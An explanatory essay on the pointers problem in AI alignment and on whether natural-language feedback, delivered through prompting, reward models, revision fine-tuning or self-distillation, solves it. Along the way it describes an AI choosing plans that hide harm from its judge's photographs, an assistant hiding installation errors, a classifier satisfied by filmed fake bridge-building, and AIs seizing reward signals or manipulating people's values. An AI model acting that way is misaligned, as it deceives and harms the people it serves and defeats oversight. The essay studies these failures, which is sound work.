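# The Pointers Problem and Whether Natural-Language Feedback Solves It

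## The problem: people value things they infer and never observe

The pointers problem is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. The problem is how to get from something a person cares about, such as a friend's happiness, to something an AI can aim at. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gave it its present form. People care about other people, trees and cars, but they know of them only by inference from the light and sound that reach them. What they value is therefore part of their picture of the world. An AI has its own picture, which may divide the world up differently, and some parts of the human picture may match nothing at all. To serve a person's values, an AI needs a pointer, which is a link from the parts of that person's picture to parts of its own or to things in the world.

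In 2020, the alignment researcher Wentworth thought the lack of a way to make such links was the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Language models have since made one solution look easy, because people can say what they mean in ordinary words and the models usually respond sensibly. Whether this is enough depends on exactly what would count as solving the problem, which is easier to see in a small mathematical model than in a general discussion of human values.

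### World models, latent variables, causal graphs and utility

A world model is the internal picture an agent uses to predict and explain what it observes. Someone who hears a key turn in the front door at six o'clock expects her flatmate to come in, because her world model includes a flatmate with regular hours.

A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers and never directly observes. For example, people can see a stranger on the bus smile, but they have to infer whether the stranger is happy, and the smile could be a grimace. Latent variables are nearly everywhere. Even a tree is something people infer from the light and sound that reach them, and no amount of video would reveal the position of every atom in it.

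A causal graph is a diagram of such a model. Each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. For example, rain and a sprinkler both have arrows to a wet lawn. The direction of the arrows distinguishes observing a variable from changing it. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it rained, but wetting the lawn doesn't cause rain.

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a commuter rates a dry bicycle ride to work at 10, a wet one at 0 and the bus at 6. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she cycles. If she thinks it is 50%, the expected utility of cycling falls to 5, so she takes the bus.

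Today's AI systems get their world models from training. In pretraining, a program adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network so that it gets better at predicting the next token, or piece of text, in an enormous collection. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the scale at millions of update steps, billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. The network's internal variables form because they help with prediction, and nobody picks them. Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training, in which developers adjust the same parameters using chosen examples or scores for the network's outputs, so that it follows instructions, for example, or declines dangerous requests. Roughly, most of a model's variables come from pretraining, and developers use fine-tuning to try to tie its behaviour to the right ones.

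### An agent that values what it cannot see

Wentworth's stand-in for a person is the ideal decision-maker of the textbooks. The agent has a causal graph over a set of variables $X$ and a utility function $u$ of those variables. For every action $a$ open to it, the agent works out the utility it expects if it does $a$,

$$E[u(X) \mid do(a)],$$

and it takes the action with the highest figure. It has no biases and makes no slips. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so it never has to model itself. If pointing turns out to be hard even for so tidy an agent, human irrationality can't be the reason.

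Two further features make the agent more like a person. Most of $X$ is latent, and the agent never computes much of it. A program can handle an infinite list in the same way, by storing a rule for producing entries and computing only the entries that are needed. In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth illustrated this with a utility function that is a sum, $u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i)$. If a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent can compare its options by $f(X_3)$ alone, because every other term is the same for every option. One of those other terms may be the happiness of some person in Mumbai, which the agent values without ever thinking about it.

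The inputs to $u$ are the true values of the variables. A person who hopes her friend is happy wants the friend to be happy, not just to seem happy. In the formula, $u(X)$ is how good things are, while $E[u(X)]$ is how good the agent estimates them to be from its evidence. The agent may never learn how much the two differ. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver secretly left the name off, Wentworth would lose something he cared about without ever finding out.

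An agent's behaviour depends only on the expectation $E[u(X)]$. Suppose two worlds differ in something the agent values but give it exactly the same evidence. The agent computes the same expectation in both, so it acts the same way. An observer who records its choices or asks it to rank options learns about $E[u(X)]$, but cannot distinguish the two worlds however much of this data they collect. An AI has little other evidence. In Wentworth's setup, neither the AI nor its designers can look into the agent's model. They can observe its behaviour and perhaps the physical system it runs on, and the agent's own introspection is partial and not fully reliable.

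### The killing that stays out of the news

Wentworth's opening example shows how this gap can lead an AI to learn the wrong preference. To learn what someone prefers, an AI shows her pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that few outsiders watch. The AI has no evidence yet that she would care, so it has no reason to choose pictures that reveal the killing, and she ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds she does see mass graves, mostly in shots of news broadcasts, and she ranks those worlds low. Her answers fit the rule that mass graves on the news are bad, and an AI that learns this rule will favour worlds where killings go unreported over worlds where they make the news.

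Suppose the judge cares only about whether anyone gets killed, so $u$ is 1 for a world where nobody does and 0 for a world where somebody does. Her estimate for a plan is then the probability, given the photographs, that nobody gets killed.

| Plan | What the photographs show | Judge's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden killing | Clean streets, open markets | 0.99 | 0 |
| Harmless but untidy | Rubble, litter, an angry queue | 0.90 | 1 |

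She thinks there is a 1% chance that something terrible is happening out of frame when she sees the clean streets, and a 10% chance when she sees the rubble. An AI that ranks plans by her estimate of their value therefore picks the plan with the clean streets, whose true value is 0.

Her reasoning is sound. If 99 in 100 worlds that look like the first set of photographs really are peaceful, 0.99 is the right figure. The gap between value and estimate doesn't come from noise either, so asking her ten thousand times, or asking ten thousand people, changes nothing as long as everyone sees the same pictures. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) has since defined this gap formally, with the example of a software assistant that hides the error messages of a failed installation.

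One possible fix is to have the AI describe the actions it could take instead of showing pictures, so that the person ranks the actions directly. She would then be judging $E[u(X) \mid do(a)]$ for each action $a$. Wentworth grants that this would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, an accurate world model, and variables in that model for everything the AI might do. People have none of these. They cannot trace all the effects of a complicated plan, and they may be wrong about the effects they do trace. Their world models also have no variables at all for some actions. For example, a premodern thinker could not have evaluated a programme of genetic engineering, because nothing in his world model corresponded to genes.

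### Strangers one will never meet

A person may care about the happiness of people her choices will never affect. Nobody can then tell from her choices whether she cares, or how much. Suppose one person has utility $u(X) = f(X_3) + f(X_9)$, where $X_9$ is the happiness of a distant stranger, and another has $u(X) = f(X_3)$. If their actions only ever affect $X_3$, the two will always make the same decisions.

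Wentworth notes that this holds even for a flawless maximiser, so it isn't only a matter of people being biased or saying one thing and doing another. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* starts from the same fact that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The gap would be harmless if the AI could affect no more than the person can. But a powerful AI might well be able to affect $X_9$, and the record of her choices gives it no guidance about that variable.

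Talking is the natural remedy here, since a person can say that she cares about strangers' happiness. This is an advantage over inferring her values from her choices, but it assumes that "happiness" refers to the right variable in the AI's model.

### Ghosts

In the cases so far, there was a fact about how well things were going, and the difficulty was finding it out. Wentworth points out that calling an estimate wrong assumes there is a real value it differs from. His example of where that assumption fails is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for him.

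Many readers found this puzzling, and *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) discusses two of their confusions. The first is that if ghosts don't exist, it might seem that nobody has to worry about their mood. The second is that a person who learned ghosts don't exist would change his mind about what to do, so an AI that modelled him well enough could predict the change and act on it.

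Demski then changes the story to bring the difficulty back. In the new version, you and nearly everyone you know try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy, and you explain honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives by what the ghosts would want. If you found out that there were no ghosts, you would not know what to do with yourself. You might keep the same values and drop the explanation. You might drop every value that rested on the ghosts, and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which of your values the belief in ghosts had distorted. An AI could perhaps predict which of these you would do, but your present self would not trust that reaction and would want help thinking it through.

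A commenter on Demski's post found the worry far-fetched, arguing that most of what a person values does not depend on any one variable and that someone who stops believing in ghosts still protects his family. That seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring if the variable at risk is "person" or "suffering", since many values depend on those.

### The dilemma

Wentworth defines the problem with two questions. Which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model? And what does "correspond" mean, in terms concrete enough to serve as an AI's objective? His term "pointers" comes from how a world model feels from the inside. To a person, "tree" feels like a pointer to something in the world rather than a variable in a calculation, and the problem is to work out what, if anything, it points to.

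He thinks the answer is sometimes "nothing", but not always. The concept of a perpetual motion machine has no referent, but "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that it can learn about one tree by examining another. So a solution would have to determine whether a latent variable has a counterpart and, if so, which one.

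Designers still face a dilemma about whose world model the AI should use. If the AI uses the human's, it can evaluate the human's utility function, because the model contains every variable in the function. But the human's model may predict badly, and then the AI's plans will fail because of factual errors. If the AI uses a better model of its own, its predictions improve, but the variables that the utility function needs may be undefined in that model. Wentworth contrasts this with an earlier warning by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that an AI with a badly specified model may infer the wrong values. Designers can try to improve an AI's model, but they can't choose the human's, so they have to deal with any oddities in it.

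### Earlier versions of the problem

The problem was studied before it was called the pointers problem. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a single agent that replaces its own world model with a better one. The programmers defined its goal in terms of the old model's states, and the new model has different states, so the agent can't evaluate anything until it translates the goal. In De Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics must keep a region at a fixed temperature, which depends on how atoms move. When the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them.

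One solution is to define the goal over the agent's raw sensor readings, which stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reading or a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He instead proposes translating new states into old ones. Let $O_0$ be the states of the old model, $O_1$ those of the new one, and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. A map $\phi$ turns each state in $O_1$ into a probability distribution over $O_0$, and the new state's value, given by $U \circ \phi$, is the expected utility under that distribution. De Blanc chooses $\phi$ and a companion map in the other direction to make each model match the other as closely as possible, both in how states follow from actions and in what the sensors show. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,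 a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It then discovers there are five. A simple search program found a map that sends the new left end to the old left end and the new right end to the old right end, and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives the rightmost square a utility of 1 and all the others 0, which is the intuitive answer.

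The example is easier than the general case because the agent can observe its goal: its sensors show when it is at an end of the corridor. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503, but nothing in the map establishes whether the middle square is half as good. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was computationally intractable for large models.

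A review posted beneath Wentworth's essay compares the pointers problem with de Blanc's work, in which one agent changes models, whereas Wentworth considers translation from a user's model to an AI's. The reviewer mainly objects that Wentworth treats the user's model as fixed, even though people learn. The reviewer proposes that a person's values are defined on a deliberately loose basic model, and that every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map $\iota$ back to the basic model. With a reward function $r$ on the basic model, the value of a state under any hypothesis is $r \circ \iota$. This is de Blanc's construction, except that the maps are given from the start instead of being searched for after a crisis. The proposal softens the dilemma, since a person can be wrong about most things and still have well-defined values. However, the basic model never changes, so the proposal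 works only to the extent that this model is loose enough for the truth to fit into it.

The word "pointer" comes from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, as Wentworth acknowledges. *Embedded Agency*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Demski's first post on "stable pointers to value", from 2017. In the sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski considers how to teach a system to build bridges by example. If a classifier learns from camera footage, the system can satisfy it by playing a film of bridge-building in front of the camera. Applying the classifier to the state of the system's world model instead prevents this, because the plan to play a film involves no physical bridge. When the world model improves, the classifier can relearn the old examples in the new terms. Demski objects that people had to label those examples. The hypothesis that "building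 a bridge" means "the situations that people labelled as building a bridge" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and fits better wherever a labeller has made a mistake. More examples cannot rule it out, since that would take an example that people label both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

Demski tentatively suggests solving this by letting people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples, for instance by classifying imaginary worlds with bridges but nobody to label them. The AI would then have to explain its model in terms people can follow, which he expects to be a large problem in itself.

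### The separate problems inside this one

After Wentworth's essay, readers disagreed about which difficulty it was describing, and Demski distinguished several. He sees Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it, as underlying them all. The law explains why an approximate pointer is rarely good enough. In the example of the judge with the photographs, suppose that 1 plan in 100 hides a killing and that those plans always look slightly better than the honest ones. The judge's reliability stays the same, but harm becomes more likely as the AI chooses from more plans. An AI that takes a plan at random does harm 1% of the time. An AI that takes the best-looking of 10 plans does harm about 10% of the time, since one bad plan in the batch is enough. With 500 plans, the figure is over 99%.

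The problems on Demski's list are these:

- Amplified values: people lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds by their own lights, so it is unclear what a better evaluation of their values would even be. Proposals include letting AIs debate in front of human judges, and asking what people would think if they knew more and were somewhat smarter.
- The compressed pointer: nobody can write out human values in full. A small amount of information has to set the AI on the way to learning the rest.
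- Identifiability: many utility functions fit the same behaviour. An agent that skilfully maximises $u$ and one that perversely minimises $-u$ make the same choices, and Stuart Armstrong, who works on value learning, has argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't tell them apart. A classic theorem of Leonard Savage does recover a unique utility function from choices, but only from choices among all possible assignments of outcomes to states. With just ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion of these, most of them absurd.
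- Ontology mismatch: even a perfect copy of someone's values comes in terms of that person's variables, and the AI may not have them. Demski's example is depression, which people treat as one hidden condition and which may be a cluster of symptoms that feed one another.
- Wireheading and manipulation: an AI that acts on a reward signal has a reason to seize the signal. An AI that acts on people's values, while still unsure of them, has a reason to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

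Demski reads Wentworth as writing mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the amplification problem mixed in. This matters for any claim that language solves the pointers problem, because a method can do very well on one problem on the list and leave another untouched. Plain speech helps with the compressed pointer because a short sentence can call up much that the listener already knows. Whether it helps with ontology mismatch depends on which concepts the listener already has.

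### Four conditions for a pointer that works

According to these arguments, a given AI's pointer to a given variable that a person values succeeds only if it meets four conditions.

1. A counterpart exists. Something in the AI's world model, or in the world, corresponds to the variable that the person's values are about. With ghosts this fails, and no improvement in the teaching can mend it.
2. The signal picks out the counterpart and not a near neighbour. Demski's labels fail here, because they fit "bridge" and "what people labelled as a bridge" equally well.
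3. Training ties the AI's behaviour to the counterpart and not to the judge's estimate of it. An AI could have an excellent concept of killing, could tell it apart from bad press, and could still choose the plan with the spotless photographs because spotless photographs are what earned high scores.
4. The tie holds when the AI searches hard for high-scoring outcomes. A link between score and value that is sound enough for choosing among ten plans can give way among five hundred.

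## How feedback in words enters a model's training

Suppose a language model summarises a mortgage offer for a customer. The summary gives the monthly payment, the term and the fees, but mentions only in its last line that the interest rate is fixed for two years and may then rise. The customer replies, "This summary hides the main risk."

The sentence is ambiguous in two places. "The main risk" could be the rate rise or the penalty for repaying early, and "hides" could mean that the summary omits the risk or buries it. A person or a model has to settle both points before the sentence can change how a model writes summaries. Developers have four main ways to use the sentence. They can put it in the prompt, turn it into a preference or a score, train the model on a revision that takes it into account, or train the model to behave as if it had the feedback even when it doesn't. These methods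 differ in who interprets the sentence and in how much of it is retained in the model's weights.

### An instruction in the prompt

The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The probability that the model produces output $y$ from input $x$, here the mortgage offer, is $\pi(y \mid x)$. Adding the feedback $f$ to the prompt changes this probability to $\pi(y \mid x, f)$ but leaves the weights unchanged. A capable model will now probably put the rate rise near the top. The model itself interprets the feedback, since the associations it formed in training determine which risk counts as the main one.

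*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of using feedback in words and distinguishes them mainly by whether the feedback changes the model's weights. Feedback in the prompt doesn't change them, so it redirects only one episode, and the next customer's summary comes from an unchanged model. Software can save the feedback and add it to later prompts, but then a bad note keeps causing mistakes.

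The method also needs a model that can already use feedback given in words. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, gave versions of GPT-3 a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three particular ones. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion parameters and 1% for the smallest. Those models are now old, but the newest training methods also depend on the model's ability.

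### A preference or a score

The most common way to train a model on people's judgements is to ask for comparisons. The model writes two summaries, $a$ and $b$, and a judge picks the better one. The customer's complaint about $a$ is then recorded only as a preference for $b$ over $a$.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the answers, treating the function as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". The function therefore models people's choices, including those they made because something misled them.

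With language models, the fitted function is a reward model, which gives each output a score $r$. The standard formula for the probability that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p_a / (p_a + p_b)$. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(a)}$ then gives the sigmoid.

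Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the output the judge chose and $y^-$ the one the judge rejected. Developers then train the language model to write outputs with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model. It replaces $r(y)$ with the logarithm of the ratio of $y$'s probability under the trained model to its probability under the original.

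In this route the interpreter is the judge, who may be a person or another language model. The record contains only an input, a winner and a loser, so the reason for the choice is lost. A second customer might prefer $b$ because it is longer and feels more thorough, but her choice would produce the same record and the same adjustment to the weights as the first customer's.

For example, suppose the score depends on two features, $r = w_R R + w_L L$, where $R$ is 1 if the summary opens with the risk and 0 if it doesn't, and $L$ is its length in paragraphs. Suppose also that in every pair the winner opens with the risk and is one paragraph longer. Then $r(b) - r(a) = w_R + w_L$, and the data determine only the sum. A reward model with $w_R = 2$ and $w_L = 0$ rewards opening with the risk, and one with $w_R = 0$ and $w_L = 2$ rewards length. Both give every recorded choice a probability of 88%.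 Their rankings differ only on new cases, such as a short summary that opens with the risk against a long one that doesn't. More varied pairs would distinguish the two models, but the customer's sentence had already ruled out length.

People may prefer a revised summary because it is longer, rather than because it follows the feedback. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, compared ways of choosing among five revised summaries. Human evaluators preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, but preferred the revision that a language model judged to take best account of the feedback to a random one only 56% of the time.

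Some methods score each step of an answer instead of the whole. This shows where a mistake is but still discards the judge's explanation. Written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, enter training when a model applies them to particular outputs, either by judging the outputs or by revising them as described below.

### How much a sentence can carry

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. If an observer expects the judge to choose $b$ with probability $p$, then learning the choice gives

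$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is one half. Disagreement lowers the figure. On a selected set of pairs in the 2023 experiment, the annotators' choices matched the researchers' own 81% of the time. If the researchers were right and the annotators' errors went equally in both directions, each choice carried about $1 - H(0.81) = 0.3$ bits about which summary was better.

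A sentence can provide more information than a comparison. If the customer could have made any of 1,024 equally likely complaints, learning which one she made gives 10 bits, as much as ten perfect comparisons or more than thirty of the noisy ones. However, a random string of letters is also hard to predict, and it contains no information about mortgages. Her complaint gives 10 bits about the summary she wants only if the recipient can match each possible complaint to a different change in the summary. A recipient that can't distinguish a rate rise from a repayment penalty learns less from her sentence.

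People also struggle to write such sentences. In the user study *Feedback by Design* (2026), several participants found it hard to express what was wrong with a response, and one reported sometimes knowing what they wanted but being unable to phrase it so that the model would understand. People can compare responses without being able to explain their preference. Comparisons are also cheap enough to collect in bulk, and many weak signals add up. Tayal and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on people's preferences.

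### A revision written from the criticism

Another way to use the customer's complaint is to have a model rewrite the summary in response to it, and then to fine-tune on the rewritten version. Scheurer and colleagues tried this in 2022 with posts from the website Reddit:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, summarised 100 posts, and the researchers wrote a criticism of each summary.
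2. With the post, the summary and the criticism in its prompt, InstructGPT drafted 20 revisions.
3. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the criticism, as measured by an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries reached 44%, and InstructGPT with no further training reached 35%. The standard errors were about five points, so the seven-point lead over the model fine-tuned on unrevised summaries is uncertain.

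In the much larger 2023 experiment, hired annotators criticized 5,000 summaries. Their comments were more varied than the researchers' own, and choosing revisions by embedding now worked no better than choosing at random. Scheurer and colleagues therefore asked a language model whether each revision had incorporated the feedback. The fine-tuned model beat human summaries 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the human summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on unrevised summaries. The human summaries were harder to beat this time, since evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' in 72% of cases. When the researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, the win rate rose to 50.8%, which suggests that comparisons and written criticism taught the system different things.

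Here the interpreter is the model that drafts the revisions, together with whatever chooses among them. The criticism helped, but its interpretation was often poor. In the 2023 experiment, the chosen revisions addressed the most important point of the criticism 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions that the model drafted without any criticism.

The fine-tuning step raises $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $y'$ is the revision, and this expression doesn't include the criticism. In the mortgage example, the model learns from a summary that opens with the rate rise, which shows it what to do in a way that a bare preference can't. But the revision may also be longer, blunter or in a different order, and training reinforces those changes just as strongly.

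Later methods keep the criticism in the training example, so that the model learns how criticisms relate to corrections. Tayal and colleagues note that such a model may follow every criticism, including wrong ones. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to produce each answer from the question and the feedback that answer had received. They could then put feedback in the prompt before the model answered. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the model got 68.5% right when the prompt contained wholly positive feedback and 17.1% when it contained wholly negative feedback, compared with 63.8% for the original model. The model had evidently learned to associate praise with good answers and criticism with bad ones. Training could also go wrong when short answers received approving feedback, which made answers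 shorter still until their length collapsed.

### Training a model to do without the feedback

In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the same model fills both roles, but only the teacher has extra information in its context. In an early form, context distillation, the model generated outputs with a general instruction such as "Always be nice!" in its context and was then trained to produce those outputs without the instruction. Recent methods replace the general instruction with feedback on a particular answer.

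Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, illustrate their version with a request for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes a correct function, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher doesn't write a new answer. A program runs the model over the original answer again with the feedback in its context, and records the probability it now gives each possible next token. Training then minimises

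$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $\theta$ is the weights and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. The teacher's distribution stays fixed during each update, because otherwise training could close the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

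Suppose that at one position the student gives probability 0.9 to the token that includes $n$ and 0.1 to the one that leaves it out, and that the feedback reverses these probabilities for the teacher. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 9 - 0.1 \log 9$, or about 1.76. Where the feedback makes no difference, as with the word that begins the function, the divergence is zero and the position contributes nothing to the training update. The feedback therefore changes the answer where the model would have written something else if it had seen the feedback.

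The model interprets the feedback itself, as it does with a prompt, but training makes the interpretation last. With the customer's complaint in context, the model might give a higher probability to opening with "Your rate could rise after two years". Training then changes the weights so that the model is more likely to open the next mortgage offer this way, even without the complaint in context. If the model instead took the main risk to be the repayment penalty, training would preserve that interpretation.

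Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on 131 competition programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. They compared it with GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt at a problem fails, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 27.9% accuracy and reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO. The gains grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO.

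Part of the gain came from correct solutions rather than words. If the model had solved the problem in another attempt, the teacher's context could also include that solution. At an earlier stage of training, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model using criticism written in ordinary prose. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted a problem, a much larger model criticised the attempt, and the smaller model tried again. Training then raised the probability of the second attempt given the problem alone, in proportion to how far its score exceeded the average score of first attempts. A variant also trained the model to predict the criticism, so some of the critic's words influenced the weights directly.

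| Task | GRPO, score only | Self-distillation | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights-and-knaves puzzles (share correct) | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| MATH500, after training on the DeepMath problems (share correct) | 0.558 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When the researchers replaced each criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse. This supports the idea that the criticisms provide useful information beyond whether the answer was correct, although some of the benefit may come from the critic's greater knowledge of the problems. When the researchers instead rewarded the model over both attempts, with the criticism in context but no distillation, its first attempts at the knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 0.352, no better than with GRPO, so a model can become good at using feedback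 without getting better at answering before it receives any.

The form of the criticism matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that training on criticism that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27. A reference solution pushes the model to change every token, because its wording and approach differ even where the model was right, while step-by-step criticism changes only the places where the reasoning failed.

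A single model can also write the feedback, interpret it and learn from it. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares criticism by GPT-5 mini with criticism by the student itself. With the best settings, the student's own criticism improved performance on the new task about as much as the best ordinary fine-tuning, without weakening the model's existing abilities.

### Feedback that spreads too far

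The customer complained about one mortgage summary. She would presumably want the same frankness about a car loan but wouldn't want a summary of a thriller to open with what is about to happen to the hero, and her sentence doesn't mention either case.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far feedback spreads beyond the cases it was meant for. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, each meant to apply only in some contexts. One, for example, was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. For each piece, they tested Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts where the feedback applied ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), on near misses ("Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"), and on unrelated prompts, such as one about the Haitian revolution. The first column of figures below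 shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (1 is best), and the second shows how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply (0 is best).

| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 |
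| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With the feedback in the prompt, the model changed its behaviour on irrelevant questions about three quarters as much as on relevant ones, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where it fitted. Asking the model to reason about relevance first halved this spread to irrelevant questions, but also made it follow the feedback much less on relevant questions.

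C3PO, the remedy, spells out the scope through examples. GPT-4 generates prompts to which the feedback applies and near misses to which it doesn't, and the researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection. On the relevant prompts, the model writes an ordinary answer and then a revision that follows the feedback, and these become the loser and the winner of a preference pair. On all the others, its original answers become the target. The training loss combines the three sets:

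$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{relevant}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{near misses}).$$

The first term trains the model in the new behaviour. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning losses, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, that train the model to keep its old answers. This cut the unwanted change from 0.503 to 0.150, but the model followed the feedback moderately less well. GPT-4 also scored the results for most of the feedback, so the figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4 about where each piece of feedback applies. This matters little for feedback about the Haitian revolution, but it could matter a great deal for a complaint about hidden risks.

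Later work has found that feedback can be applied both too narrowly and too broadly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether models extend a user's stated preference to new cases with the same underlying reason. When the preference appeared only in the earlier conversation, the models applied it too narrowly, doing worse on the new cases than on the original ones. A reminder helped several of them. Developers also have to decide whether one user's feedback should apply to other users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model sorts users' comments into objective errors, which developers should correct for everyone, and personal tastes, which they shouldn't. Human annotators then check whether the model has confused the two in either direction.

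The customer's six words don't specify how broadly they apply or which risk is the main one. She knows what she meant, but the interpreter of her sentence has to infer it using existing concepts. Depending on the route, that interpreter is a judge choosing between summaries, GPT-4 generating near misses, or the model under training as it predicts its next token. People who think language solves the pointers problem and people who think it doesn't can agree that, in every route, the words act through the interpreter's own variables.

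## The case that words supply the reference

Feedback in words has to act through the listener's own variables, but that causes trouble only if the listener lacks the right ones. The customer who complains about her mortgage summary depends on her adviser's concepts too, and a good adviser will usually understand her. Several writers expect a capable AI to understand people at least as well, because it will have learned from a vast amount of human writing what they mean by "risk", "happiness" and "killing". A person could then refer to the right variable just by naming it, and reference would not be one of the remaining difficulties of alignment.

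### An alien that understands happiness

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued this view in the comments on Wentworth's essay. Ngo expected an advanced AI to understand very well what he meant by English words, and also what a more intelligent version of himself, with more coherent concepts, would want those words to refer to. Wentworth had asked which variables in another world model correspond to the ones a person's values are about. Ngo answered that a person can find them by saying what she means.

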